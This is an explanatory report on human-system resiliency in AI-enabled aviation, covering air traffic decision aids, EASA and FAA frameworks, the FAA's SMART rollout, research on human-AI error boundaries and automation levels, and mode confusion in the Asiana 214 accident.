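# Human-system resiliency in AI-enabled aviation: what design, training and procedures contribute

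## What is human-system resiliency, and where does AI enter aviation?

Human-system resiliency is the ability of people and their technology together to keep or regain acceptable performance when equipment fails, information degrades or something happens that the designers did not expect. In aviation, the people are mainly pilots and air traffic controllers, whom specialists call operators. The technology includes autopilots, collision warnings and traffic-planning software, and some of it now uses artificial intelligence.

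Suppose an air traffic controller is responsible for a block of high-altitude airspace. Part of the job is to spot conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft whose paths will bring them closer together than the rules allow, and to tell one of the pilots to turn, climb or descend in good time. A software tool predicts where each aircraft will be over the next 15 minutes, flags the conflicts and proposes a manoeuvre for each. On most days the proposals are good and the controller accepts nearly all of them. Then an unusual line of storms comes through. Pilots ask to deviate around the clouds, the winds are unlike those in the data engineers used to build the tool, and its predictions increasingly differ from the aircraft's actual paths. The tool shows no fault warning and its proposals keep arriving in the usual format, but some of them now direct an aircraft towards the weather or into a second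 conflict.

A controller who knows that the tool assumes aircraft will hold their planned routes has reason to distrust it as soon as the first pilot deviates, and can go back to separating traffic unaided while there is still room. A colleague with the same tool in the same storm who knows only that it is usually right may see several bad proposals before distrusting it, and may be slow at working without it after months of accepting its advice.

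*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) already described decision aids for resolving conflicts as especially important for the near future. By the time Yenson, Phillips and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote *Exploring human-system resiliency in air traffic management technologies* (2015), decision support tools (software that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person decides) were entering US air traffic control to reduce costs and improve capacity and safety. The paper raises concerns about how these tools affect controllers' awareness of the traffic, and about people relying on them too much or too little. It also asks whether controller and tool together could recover to a suitable level of performance in "off-nominal" situations, those outside normal operating conditions. It calls a system brittle if it performs well in normal conditions but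 poorly in degraded or adverse ones.

If storms like the one above come twice a year, a brittle tool that fails in both of them can still look good in the annual statistics. This is one reason accuracy is an incomplete guide to resiliency. Yenson and colleagues proposed a framework to help developers write resiliency requirements for the automation of NextGen, the US modernisation programme of the time. Their paper predates the present wave of machine learning and offers concepts more than evidence.

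### Robustness and resilience

The wider field is resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how organisations and their equipment keep working under changing conditions, and why they sometimes fail. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, described a resilient system as one that can anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. In the storm, a supervisor would anticipate by reading the forecast before the shift and warning that the tool may do badly. The controller monitors by comparing the predicted tracks with the real ones, and responds by setting the tool aside and asking neighbouring sectors to send fewer aircraft. The organisation learns afterwards if the controller reports the episode and someone changes the software, the manual or the training because of it. Much of this happens away from the controller's screen, so an organisation can weaken resiliency without changing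 the tool, for instance by leaving reports unread.

Robustness is narrower than resilience. In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, a perspective paper for an October 2025 workshop, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues define robustness as resistance to known or expected errors, and resilience as active adaptation to unforeseen events or gradual degradation. An airliner that can fly on one engine is robust against the loss of the other because its designers planned for it. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines shortly after take-off from New York, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. Torsi and colleagues attribute the outcome to the crew's instant recognition of the damage and quick but deliberate weighing of the options. The case illustrates resilience, but it is a famous success chosen after the event, so it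 doesn't show how often crews manage anything similar.

Their air traffic example is closer to the controller in the storm. An AI tool proposes the best solution to a conflict in terms of efficiency and fuel. The controller knows of turbulence or military activity in the next sector that the model leaves out, and chooses a wider and safer manoeuvre. The example is hypothetical, and it assumes the controller knows that the model leaves these factors out. A real controller may not know this, and would then be unable to correct for the omission.

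### What the operator has to keep track of

Several terms describe that knowledge. A *mode* is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to the same input. The conflict tool might have one mode that favours the shortest detour and another that favours the fewest instructions to pilots, so its proposal for the same two aircraft would depend on the mode. Autopilots have many modes, and some change without the pilot doing anything at that moment. For example, when a climbing aircraft nears its selected altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off. Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active, what it will do next and what could change it.

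*State* is broader and covers the system's whole condition at a given moment, including its mode, its health, its inputs and whether it is within its limits. In the storm, the conflict tool is still in its usual mode and no component has failed, but its state has changed because the traffic no longer behaves like the traffic the tool was built for. An operator could therefore have perfect mode awareness and still miss the problem.

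*Situation awareness* is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It covers the aircraft and the weather as well as the automation. A *mental model* is the operator's longer-lasting working understanding of how the system behaves and when it errs. A mental model can leave out a lot of detail and still be useful, as long as it is right about the errors that are dangerous.

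An AI function's cliffs should appear in its *operational design domain* (ODD), the specified conditions under which the function is designed to work. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper that prepares for formal rules, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the AI component inside it. For the conflict tool, an ODD might list altitudes, aircraft types, traffic densities, wind speeds and the maximum age of the weather data. Engineers write this list, but the controller may have to notice when the traffic no longer fits it, because conditions can move outside the ODD gradually and without any alarm.

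### Rule-coded, learned and learning systems

Operators have used automation for decades, and most of it follows rules that engineers wrote. A conventional autopilot holding altitude compares the measured altitude with the selected one and uses an equation to calculate how far to move the controls. Many such rules can interact in ways that surprise a crew, but an engineer can trace the surprise to particular rules and the requirements behind them.

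Developers build a learned system differently. In supervised learning, the approach EASA focuses on most, they collect examples and pair each with the right answer. An algorithm runs the examples through a model, a cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The examples for a conflict tool could be past traffic situations, each paired with the instruction an experienced controller gave. After training, the developers freeze the numbers and put the model into service. No line of its code deals with thunderstorms, so its behaviour in a storm depends on how many storms were in the training data, what kind they were, and how well the model generalises from them to a new one.

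EASA counts the opacity of machine-learning models among the main challenges because it makes them harder to verify than rule-based software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, wrote its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* after a series of meetings with industry in 2023 and 2024. The roadmap points out that conventional safety methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which is often impossible when the system learned its task. In those cases, the pilot's manual will also lack a full explanation.

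The FAA also distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned system is static and keeps what it acquired in training, under the designer's control, while a learning system continues to adapt in the environment where it operates. Operators can practise with a learned system in a simulator, share experience with colleagues and build a mental model that stays valid until the next software update. With a learning system, their understanding could become wrong within a few months without anyone announcing a change.

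Collision avoidance, which pilots know well, is an example of the move from written rules to learned behaviour. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers wrote logic for the kinds of encounter they foresaw. According to the FAA, the newer standard, ACAS X, replaces that logic with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. Much of ACAS X comes from optimisation against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, so it is a borderline case of what most people now call machine learning. James Kuchar, in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), calls TCAS extremely successful but very rigid. It tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than when engineers designed it. The laboratory was still developing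 and testing ACAS X in July 2025.

The FAA holds that the profession should treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems, unless AI poses a risk that other automation does not. That seems like the right starting point, and it makes decades of research on autopilots and alerting systems relevant to AI. Opacity is the main reason for caution in applying that research. A learned system may have no rule that a confused pilot could look up, as they could in principle with a conventional autopilot.

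### How much the system decides

EASA sorts AI applications by the authority they hold. Its definition of AI includes logic-based and statistical methods, but the second issue of its concept paper covers only machine learning.

| EASA level | Who decides | Who acts | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance to human | The operator, with support from the system | The operator | Takes every decision and every action |
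| 2: human-AI teaming | The operator, or the system under the operator's direction | The operator or the system | Keeps full oversight and can override at any time |
| 3A: advanced automation with a safeguard | The system | The system | Monitors remotely |
| 3B: advanced automation without supervision | The system | The system | None |

The conflict tool in the storm belongs at Level 1, since nothing happens until the controller speaks to a pilot. Automatic taxiing, a use case that EASA has studied with Boeing, would fit Level 2 if the system steered the aircraft while the pilots watched and could take over. A cargo drone that picks its own diversion airfield while someone on the ground monitors several such flights might fit Level 3A.

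Bad advice from a Level 1 system does harm only if a person acts on it, but a Level 2 system can carry out a bad decision itself, and harm follows unless a person notices and intervenes in time. The operator's knowledge of the system's state therefore matters more at Level 2, even though the operator has less to do with the task from minute to minute. EASA is moving slowly and will at first accept supervised learning only in components below the highest tiers of safety criticality.

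EASA and the FAA disagree about the word "teaming". EASA uses it in the name of Level 2, and Torsi and colleagues want air traffic AI to work as a "collaborative teammate". The FAA rejects such language on safety grounds, saying that "AI cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions." It cites the industry's experience with complex automation, which showed that pilots need a solid understanding of a system's modes, operation and malfunctions. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague will wrongly expect it to fail as a colleague does. An overloaded human controller sounds strained, slows down or asks for help, but the conflict tool's proposals look the same whether it is performing well or badly.

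The FAA's argument is stronger to the extent that vocabulary shapes mental models, but experiments are needed to establish how much it does. The dispute also concerns responsibility. EASA keeps the operator accountable for the operation throughout Level 2. The FAA stresses that as automation takes over tasks, the designer becomes responsible for whether the system meets its requirements. These positions are compatible, but operators can be accountable for a system only if the designer has told them its limits.

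### What is in use in late 2026

Aviation already uses AI that makes recommendations, mostly in planning. Airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow their progress from the ground, were early users. Ishara (2026), in *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, reported in April that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines had been using recommendations from Flyways, a tool from the start-up Air Space Intelligence, for five years. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, is testing a traffic tool, and several manufacturers are building prototypes, as Ortutay and Funk (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*.

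Research projects go further. Torsi and colleagues describe CODA, a system still under development that forecasts when a controller will be overloaded and takes over some tasks before that happens. Its forecasts combine traffic data with physiological signals of the controller's workload, attention and fatigue. In preliminary simulations, controllers reported less workload in dense traffic and detected conflicts sooner with CODA than without it. These results are for CODA working as intended, so they don't show how a controller would fare if it misjudged the workload or handed tasks back at a bad moment.

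By far the largest deployment is the FAA's traffic-planning programme, SMART. The agency's one-page description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, presents it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. The software analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions, predicts where traffic will build up, and recommends routes and departure times. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence developed it under a 12-year, $875 million contract awarded in June 2026. Operations began on 21 September with flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

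Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes how the FAA handles SMART's recommendations. Specialists in Washington review the data and send a proposal to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where managers decide whether to act on it. SMART does not tell controllers how to keep aircraft apart, and they remain responsible for separation. This looks like Level 1 in EASA's terms, although EASA has no authority over SMART. The process offers several chances to catch a poor recommendation, but the managers who make the final decision work at some distance from the data and model behind it.

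SMART is supposed to improve, among other main things, how flights are planned around weather. According to Ortutay and Funk, who cite a government fact sheet, the FAA currently closes storm-affected airspace in large rectangular blocks, although real storms are irregular and often have gaps through which aircraft could safely fly. SMART should let planners use those gaps, which would recover a great deal of airspace if the forecasts are good. But if a gap closes earlier than predicted, the controllers in that sector could have more aircraft and less room than they would have had under the rectangular closure. A planning tool can therefore leave a controller with a version of the storm problem even if it never proposes a manoeuvre.

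Published results so far concern efficiency. The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is between three and four flights a day over 50 days. These figures do not cover how many recommendations local managers rejected or how accurate the predictions were in bad weather.

Members of Congress have asked for that kind of information. In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages (Ocasio-Cortez's office, 2026). They had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout, but the expansion came on day 50. Three days later, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that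 the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the software has no direct data feed into air traffic control. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, asking which data the FAA had used to validate the system and what would keep traffic moving if the software went down.

The October letter also said that, according to several sources, frontline safety workers heard of the rollout only days in advance or not at all, which left them no time to learn how the system works. This is second-hand testimony from critics of the programme, but the FAA's 10 November announcement did not address the questions about training. The lawmakers also asked how much weight controllers and traffic managers should give a recommendation against everything else they know, and whether they can still override one after their facility's leadership has accepted it.

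## Why not simply make the AI more accurate?

One response to the lawmakers' questions would be to improve the software until managers and controllers rarely have a reason to override it. People would have fewer errors to catch, and developers have proven ways to raise accuracy, such as collecting more training data. However, safety depends on the decision the tool and the operator reach together, and operators may behave differently when the tool improves.

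### The error rate of the pair

Suppose the conflict tool makes a long series of proposals and the controller accepts or rejects each one. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, meaning the share of its proposals that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those errors that the controller catches and corrects, and let *w* be the rate at which the controller wrongly overrides a correct proposal. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

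joint error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The term *e*(1 − *d*) covers the AI errors the controller misses, and (1 − *e*)*w* covers the errors the controller adds. The table applies the formula to 100,000 proposals, with *w* fixed at 0.1%. The numbers are hypothetical.

| AI's error rate (*e*) | Share of errors caught (*d*) | AI errors missed | Correct proposals wrongly overridden | Joint error rate |
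|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 400 | 98 | about 0.50% |
| 1% | 40% | 600 | 99 | about 0.70% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 100 | 100 | about 0.20% |

Replacing the 2% tool with the 1% tool makes the pair worse here, because the controller now catches only 40% of the tool's errors. The change would have helped if the controller had still caught more than about 60% of them. With the 0.1% tool, the controller catches no errors, perhaps after months without seeing one, yet the pair does better than with either of the other tools. The tool alone would do better still, because the controller's mistaken overrides double the 0.1% error rate.

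The formula treats all errors alike, although a needless detour wastes fuel and a missed conflict can kill people. It also uses a single average for *d*, when a controller might catch nearly every error of one kind and none of another. Above all, it does not establish whether *d* falls as *e* falls, or by how much, which has to be measured in experiments.

### Errors that people can learn to predict

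Two tools with the same accuracy can make different kinds of error. One might fail only when the wind exceeds a certain speed, while the other fails with no pattern a controller can see. An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which boundaries people find easiest to learn.

The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a game set on a factory line. An AI called Marvin labelled each passing object as defective or not. The player could accept the label or press a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. The true labels were random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only which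 kinds of object Marvin got wrong, for example all small circles.

Bansal and colleagues had 25 workers play in each condition and found that players scored higher when one rule described Marvin's errors than when it took two. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, since players had more possible rules to consider. The randomness of Marvin's errors also affected players' choices. When Marvin was wrong on most objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, players' choices improved as the game went on. But when it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of correct choices stayed close to half.

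So *d* depends on the pattern of errors as well as their number. The size of the effect in aviation is much less certain. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it is. Players also found out after every round whether they had chosen well, whereas a controller who accepts a poor but safe manoeuvre may never discover there was a better one.

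A later experiment, reported in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), used a task a little closer to operational work. Online participants acted as commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. An AI gave its opinion on each landing. It was right every time in one phase of the study and 60% of the time in the other, where it failed under a specific condition that participants did not know about. Each phase had 90 participants, who judged ten landings each.

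Some participants saw information about dust storms, satellite positions and the angle of entry before the proposed trajectory, while others saw only the trajectory at first. Srivastava and colleagues report that seeing this context first improved people's judgement and helped them work out where the AI failed. Similarly, in the storm example, a controller who knows the weather has a better chance of guessing why the proposals look odd. But the participants were not trained operators, and the AI was wrong 40% of the time, an error rate no air traffic control centre would accept.

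*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper from July, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI error. Operators may also find it harder to learn where newer kinds of AI fail. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, describe systems that outperform people on some tasks and fail on others in brittle and often opaque ways. To an operator, such failures could look much like Marvin's scattered ones.

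If predictability matters this much, developers might do well to give up some accuracy for it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, explored a related trade-off with a simulated user. The user accepts a recommendation when the AI is confident enough and otherwise does the task unaided, which takes time and effort. In the main test, a correct decision earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and doing the task unaided subtracted half a point. A user who never makes mistakes should then accept any recommendation in which the AI has at least 75% confidence. Accuracy on recommendations below that threshold does not help the pair, because the user ignores them.

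The team therefore trained models to maximise the pair's expected score instead of the models' own accuracy. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, a simple model's accuracy fell from about 86% to 69%, but the pair's actual score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. Bansal and colleagues also used four real datasets, two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. The expected score, which relies on the model's confidence estimates, usually rose, but the actual score, which counts right and wrong decisions, fell on all four. The principle is sound, but these results give the developer of a real conflict tool little reason to accept lower accuracy.

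### When a better version breaks what people have learned

A software update can also make an operator's good mental model inaccurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts it on those patients and makes mistakes that the old version would not have caused.

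The researchers tested this with the Marvin game. Players began with an AI that was right 80% of the time, an accuracy at which accepting every label would earn nothing on average. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some players, the updated AI made errors only where the old one had, and their scores improved. For others, it also made errors on objects the old one had labelled correctly. Those players did worse than players whose AI was not updated, even though their own AI was now more accurate.

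Their performance levelled off again as they learned the new boundary, so they might have done better with the more accurate version in a longer game. That is somewhat reassuring for an office tool, where people can safely learn by making mistakes, but a controller would be learning the new boundary while handling real traffic.

Developers can produce incompatible updates without intending to. Bansal and colleagues trained prediction models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and measured the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also got right. For one model predicting deaths in hospital, the share was only 40%, although the new version was better overall. Other combinations of model and dataset scored between 53% and 76%. The jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is much larger than most updates to a mature product, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem.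 They still show that a model can become more accurate on average while making many new errors.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing what the training algorithm penalises. Normally it penalises every error regardless of what the previous version did. The researchers added an extra penalty, which they call dissonance, for errors on cases that the old version had handled correctly. Developers can set its weight, and in the researchers' tests a moderate weight made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly. Further gains in compatibility came with larger losses in accuracy.

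*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user's experience. That may suit a film recommender better than a control room, where controllers share manuals and training and take over positions from one another. Both would be harder if each controller had a slightly different version of the tool.

### More automation and worse recovery

Organisations are also tempted to give an accurate tool more of the work. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, mostly with student participants, that compared different degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the system did more of the task, or went beyond presenting information towards choosing and carrying out an action. Degree of automation is separate from accuracy, so the meta-analysis is indirect evidence about *d*. It also concerns conventional automation.

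The analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely the rankings agreed, from −1 (exact opposites) to +1 (perfect agreement). More automation went with better performance when everything worked, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. It went with worse performance when the automation failed completely and people had to take over by hand, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. Because the rankings were based on statistical significance, the correlations measure how consistent the pattern was but not how much performance improved or declined.

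The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for selecting actions. For the conflict tool, this is the difference between only flagging a pair of aircraft and also proposing a manoeuvre. The correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, because the results for individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown.

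A complete breakdown also differs from the problem in the storm, where the tool keeps running but gives bad advice. The meta-analysis's closest measure of that problem was situation awareness, which included whether people noticed wrong advice. Situation awareness tended to fall with more automation, but the correlation was a modest −0.29 across 11 experiments. Five found that it fell, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

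Jamieson and Skraaning have debated the use of such experiments with other human-factors researchers, and they doubt that laboratory data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. Newer evidence from road traffic doesn't settle the question either. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine studies of drivers using partial automation because the findings conflicted. Some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and others had not.

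The experiments make the 1% row of the table plausible but don't confirm its numbers. A designer can reasonably expect people to recover less well when a system chooses the action for them, but would need trials with real controllers to measure the difference.

### What crews contribute on ordinary flights

In the formula, the operator only checks the AI's output. Pilots and controllers do much more than that, and accident statistics capture little of this work. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) looked for it in everyday operations. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and 12 airport tower controllers with an average of 33 years of experience.

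The pilots described preparing an alternative plan before they needed one, changing speed to help other traffic, and delaying a decision until they had better information. Some of this work helps only other people, such as when a crew that hits a bird may report it on the radio so that the aircraft behind can avoid the flock. Nine of the 12 controllers said that they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly covered at least once a week, and seven said they did so every day. The pilots and controllers were describing their own good work, and the controllers had just heard a presentation on resilience, so the numbers may be too high.

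Flight recordings offered a more objective check. The NASA team trained a machine-learning algorithm on 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach and 500 that were not. The algorithm learned to recognise patterns that tend to come before excessive speed. The team then searched the normal flights for cases where such a pattern appeared and then disappeared. On one flight, the selected speed was unusually high until the crew reduced it. The aircraft slowed, and the estimated risk dropped sharply. A conventional safety count would not have recorded this event. The report describes two such flights in detail but does not estimate how common they are.

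Holbrook and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, which found that only 12.4% fully kept to the altitudes and tracks of the published arrival procedures. The analysis did not establish why, but some of the deviations may have been sensible responses to weather. A tool like the conflict predictor would misrepresent normal traffic if its model assumed that aircraft follow published routes.

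A striking number has come out of this line of research. ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from the North American pilots' union, tells readers that pilots step in to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every human error that contributes to an accident. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, explain where the inputs come from. They combine three separate sources:

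- Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents.
- Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights.
- Jets worldwide had 388 accidents in 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016.

Eighty per cent of 388 is about 310 accidents, and 20% of 244 million is about 48.8 million flights, or roughly 157,000 flights for every accident. The British pilots' union, BALPA, argues that the true ratio is probably far higher because the figure counts only malfunctions. That is a fair point about how often pilots intervene, but not every intervention prevents an accident. Many malfunctions are minor, and an automatic system could have handled some of them. Nobody knows how many of the 48.8 million flights would have crashed if the pilots had done nothing. Holbrook rightly presents the calculation as a thought experiment.

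Measuring how many accidents crews prevent requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* describes one attempt, in which NASA and the FAA studied pilots' responses in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The paper notes that little or no quantitative data existed on the number of accidents crews avert.

### The case for accuracy

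People can accept most of this and still have a strong argument for putting accuracy first. Recovery is never certain, and it takes time and attention that a busy crew may not have. If a wrong instruction leaves only a few seconds to react, *d* will be close to zero however well the operator understands the system, so only reducing *e* helps. Aviation already applies similar reasoning to collision-avoidance advice, which crews must generally obey.

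Operators also cause failures. According to statistics cited in the hydraulics study, the flight crew was a causal factor in more than 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. In a 2016 plan for flying taxis, quoted by Holbrook and colleagues, Uber treated pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators should aim for full autonomy as quickly as possible.

That conclusion needs more evidence than accident shares can provide. As engines and airframes become more reliable, the crew's share of the remaining accidents rises even if crews make no more errors than before. The share also leaves out the accidents that crews prevent. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* says "little data exists to support" claims that AI improves safety by eliminating human error. Many of the society's members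 work on making technology fit its users, so they have a professional interest in the question. But anyone who wants to remove a working safeguard should bear the burden of proof, though the 157,000 figure can't prove the opposite conclusion.

A better answer to the storm problem is to measure accuracy separately in each operating condition instead of relying on the average. Tan (2026), writing for the manufacturer Thales in *Why AI is only as trustworthy as the system around it*, says that aviation organisations care less about performance in ideal conditions than about what happens when the weather worsens or sensor inputs change. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of the conflict tool's proposals come during storms, and that it is wrong on 30% of those and 0.7% of the rest. Its average error rate is about 1%, which looks good. Developers who measured accuracy by condition would see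 the problem, and could add storms to the training data or switch the tool off in bad weather.

This removes much of the objection to accuracy as a measure, though developers can test only the conditions they think of and have few cases of the rare ones. The table is also useful to the controller. If the tool is wrong 30% of the time in storms and the controller catches 40% of those errors, about 18% of the decisions made in storms will be wrong. If knowing about the weakness helps the controller catch 90%, only about 3% will be wrong. The developers could get nearly the same result without any change in the controller's behaviour by cutting the tool's error rate in storms to 5%. Retraining the model may well be the better investment where they have enough storm data to do that, but it won't help with conditions that are missing from the table.

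## How do operators lose track of what an automated system is doing?

A controller who knows that the conflict tool is weak in storms still has to notice when that weakness is affecting it. The best evidence on how people fail to notice such problems comes from airliner cockpits, where pilots have worked with highly automated flight systems since the early 1980s. The studies and accidents below all concern this conventional automation.

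Pilots experience mode confusion when they think the automation is in one mode but it is in another, or when they know the mode but misunderstand what it does. Earl Wiener, who observed crews when airlines first introduced automated flight control, found that pilots wanted to know what the system was doing, why, how it had got there and what it would do next. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pilots still ask such questions.

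### Running two models side by side

Around 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, and separately John Rushby, developed formal methods that let engineers search for mode confusion before an aircraft enters service. These methods require two models written in the same form. The machine model lists the system's modes and specifies which mode follows each combination of mode and input. An input can be a pilot action, such as pressing a button, or an event, such as reaching the selected altitude. The user model lists the modes and transitions that the pilot believes the system has.

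The user model normally has fewer modes than the machine, which is harmless if the missing modes don't affect the pilot's task. The engineer therefore also has to write down which differences between modes matter. These could include whether the automation is controlling the aircraft's speed.

Let *m* be the machine's actual mode and *u* the mode the pilot believes in. After an input *i*, they become *f*(*m*, *i*) and *g*(*u*, *i*). Let *S*(*m*) be the true answer to the question that matters (is the automation controlling speed?) and *P*(*u*) the pilot's answer. The search then goes as follows:

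1. Start from a matching pair (*m*, *u*), where *S*(*m*) = *P*(*u*).
2. Apply the same input to both models and record the new pair.
3. Compare *S* and *P*. If they differ, the inputs so far lead to mode confusion.
4. Repeat with every possible input from every new pair, until no new pairs appear.

Rushby used a model checker for this search, a program that explores every combination the models can reach. If it finds no mismatch, that proves there is none in the models as the engineers wrote them. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu specify in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that such proofs apply to an "appropriately scaled" model. Engineers have to simplify because an airliner's autopilot and autothrottle each have several modes, and the combinations multiply quickly.

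The user model is harder to get right than the machine model. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) explains that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, while modeling people takes much more work. An engineer could base the user model on the manual, but pilots may believe something different from what it says.

The cockpit display also gives the pilot a chance to correct *u*. If the display looks different whenever *S*(*m*) changes, an attentive pilot who knows what the indications mean can follow the change. But sometimes the display looks the same in two modes that respond differently to the same input. The system then seems unpredictable, even though its designers could predict every response. Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism. Studying the manual more closely won't help a pilot who cannot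 tell which mode is active.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 307 people on board, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The pilot flying, a captain with 9,684 flight hours, was still learning the 777 and had flown it in normal service for only 33.5 hours. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The weather was good, and the crew were making a visual approach because the radio signal that guides aircraft down the glidepath was out of service.

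*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) gives the sequence of mode changes from the full report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Just over five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was 450 feet too high. The pilot had already entered 3,000 feet in the altitude selector, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the approach. To descend faster, he selected flight level change mode. The table traces the two models from that point. Its third column shows what would follow if the autothrottle was "always working", as the pilot later told investigators he had believed.

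| Input | What the automation did | What the pilot's model predicts | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects flight level change | Raised the nose and added thrust to climb to 3,000 feet | A faster descent | Yes, immediately |
| Pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle | Autothrottle changed to HOLD and stopped controlling speed | Autothrottle still controls speed | Only on the mode display |
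| Pilot selects 137 knots while flying faster than that | Levers stayed at idle | Levers stay at idle until speed falls to 137 knots | Only on the mode display |
| Speed falls to 137 knots, about 500 feet up | Levers stayed at idle and speed kept falling | Levers move forward to hold 137 knots | Yes, in the airspeed and lever position |

The first mismatch more or less corrected itself because the pilot felt the nose rise and reacted. His reaction caused the second, which was much harder to notice. While the aircraft was still above its target speed, a working autothrottle would also have kept the levers at idle, so the only sign of a difference was the word HOLD on the mode display. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it appear.

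At 500 feet, the speed was right and the aircraft was only slightly above the glidepath. But the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. Under the airline's rules, either condition required a go-around, in which the crew abandons the approach and climbs away. Below 500 feet, the two models predicted different speeds, and the crew had roughly half a minute to notice. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, too late for the engines to recover the lost speed. Jim Moore, writing for the pilots' association AOPA, reported that the crew began the go-around 11 seconds before impact and that starting nine seconds sooner could have been enough.

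The display had also shown HOLD earlier in the approach, as the aircraft descended through 6,300 feet. It was harmless then because the autopilot was keeping the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, the same word meant that only the pilot was controlling speed. To read the display correctly, a pilot had to know what the autothrottle and autopilot modes meant in combination.

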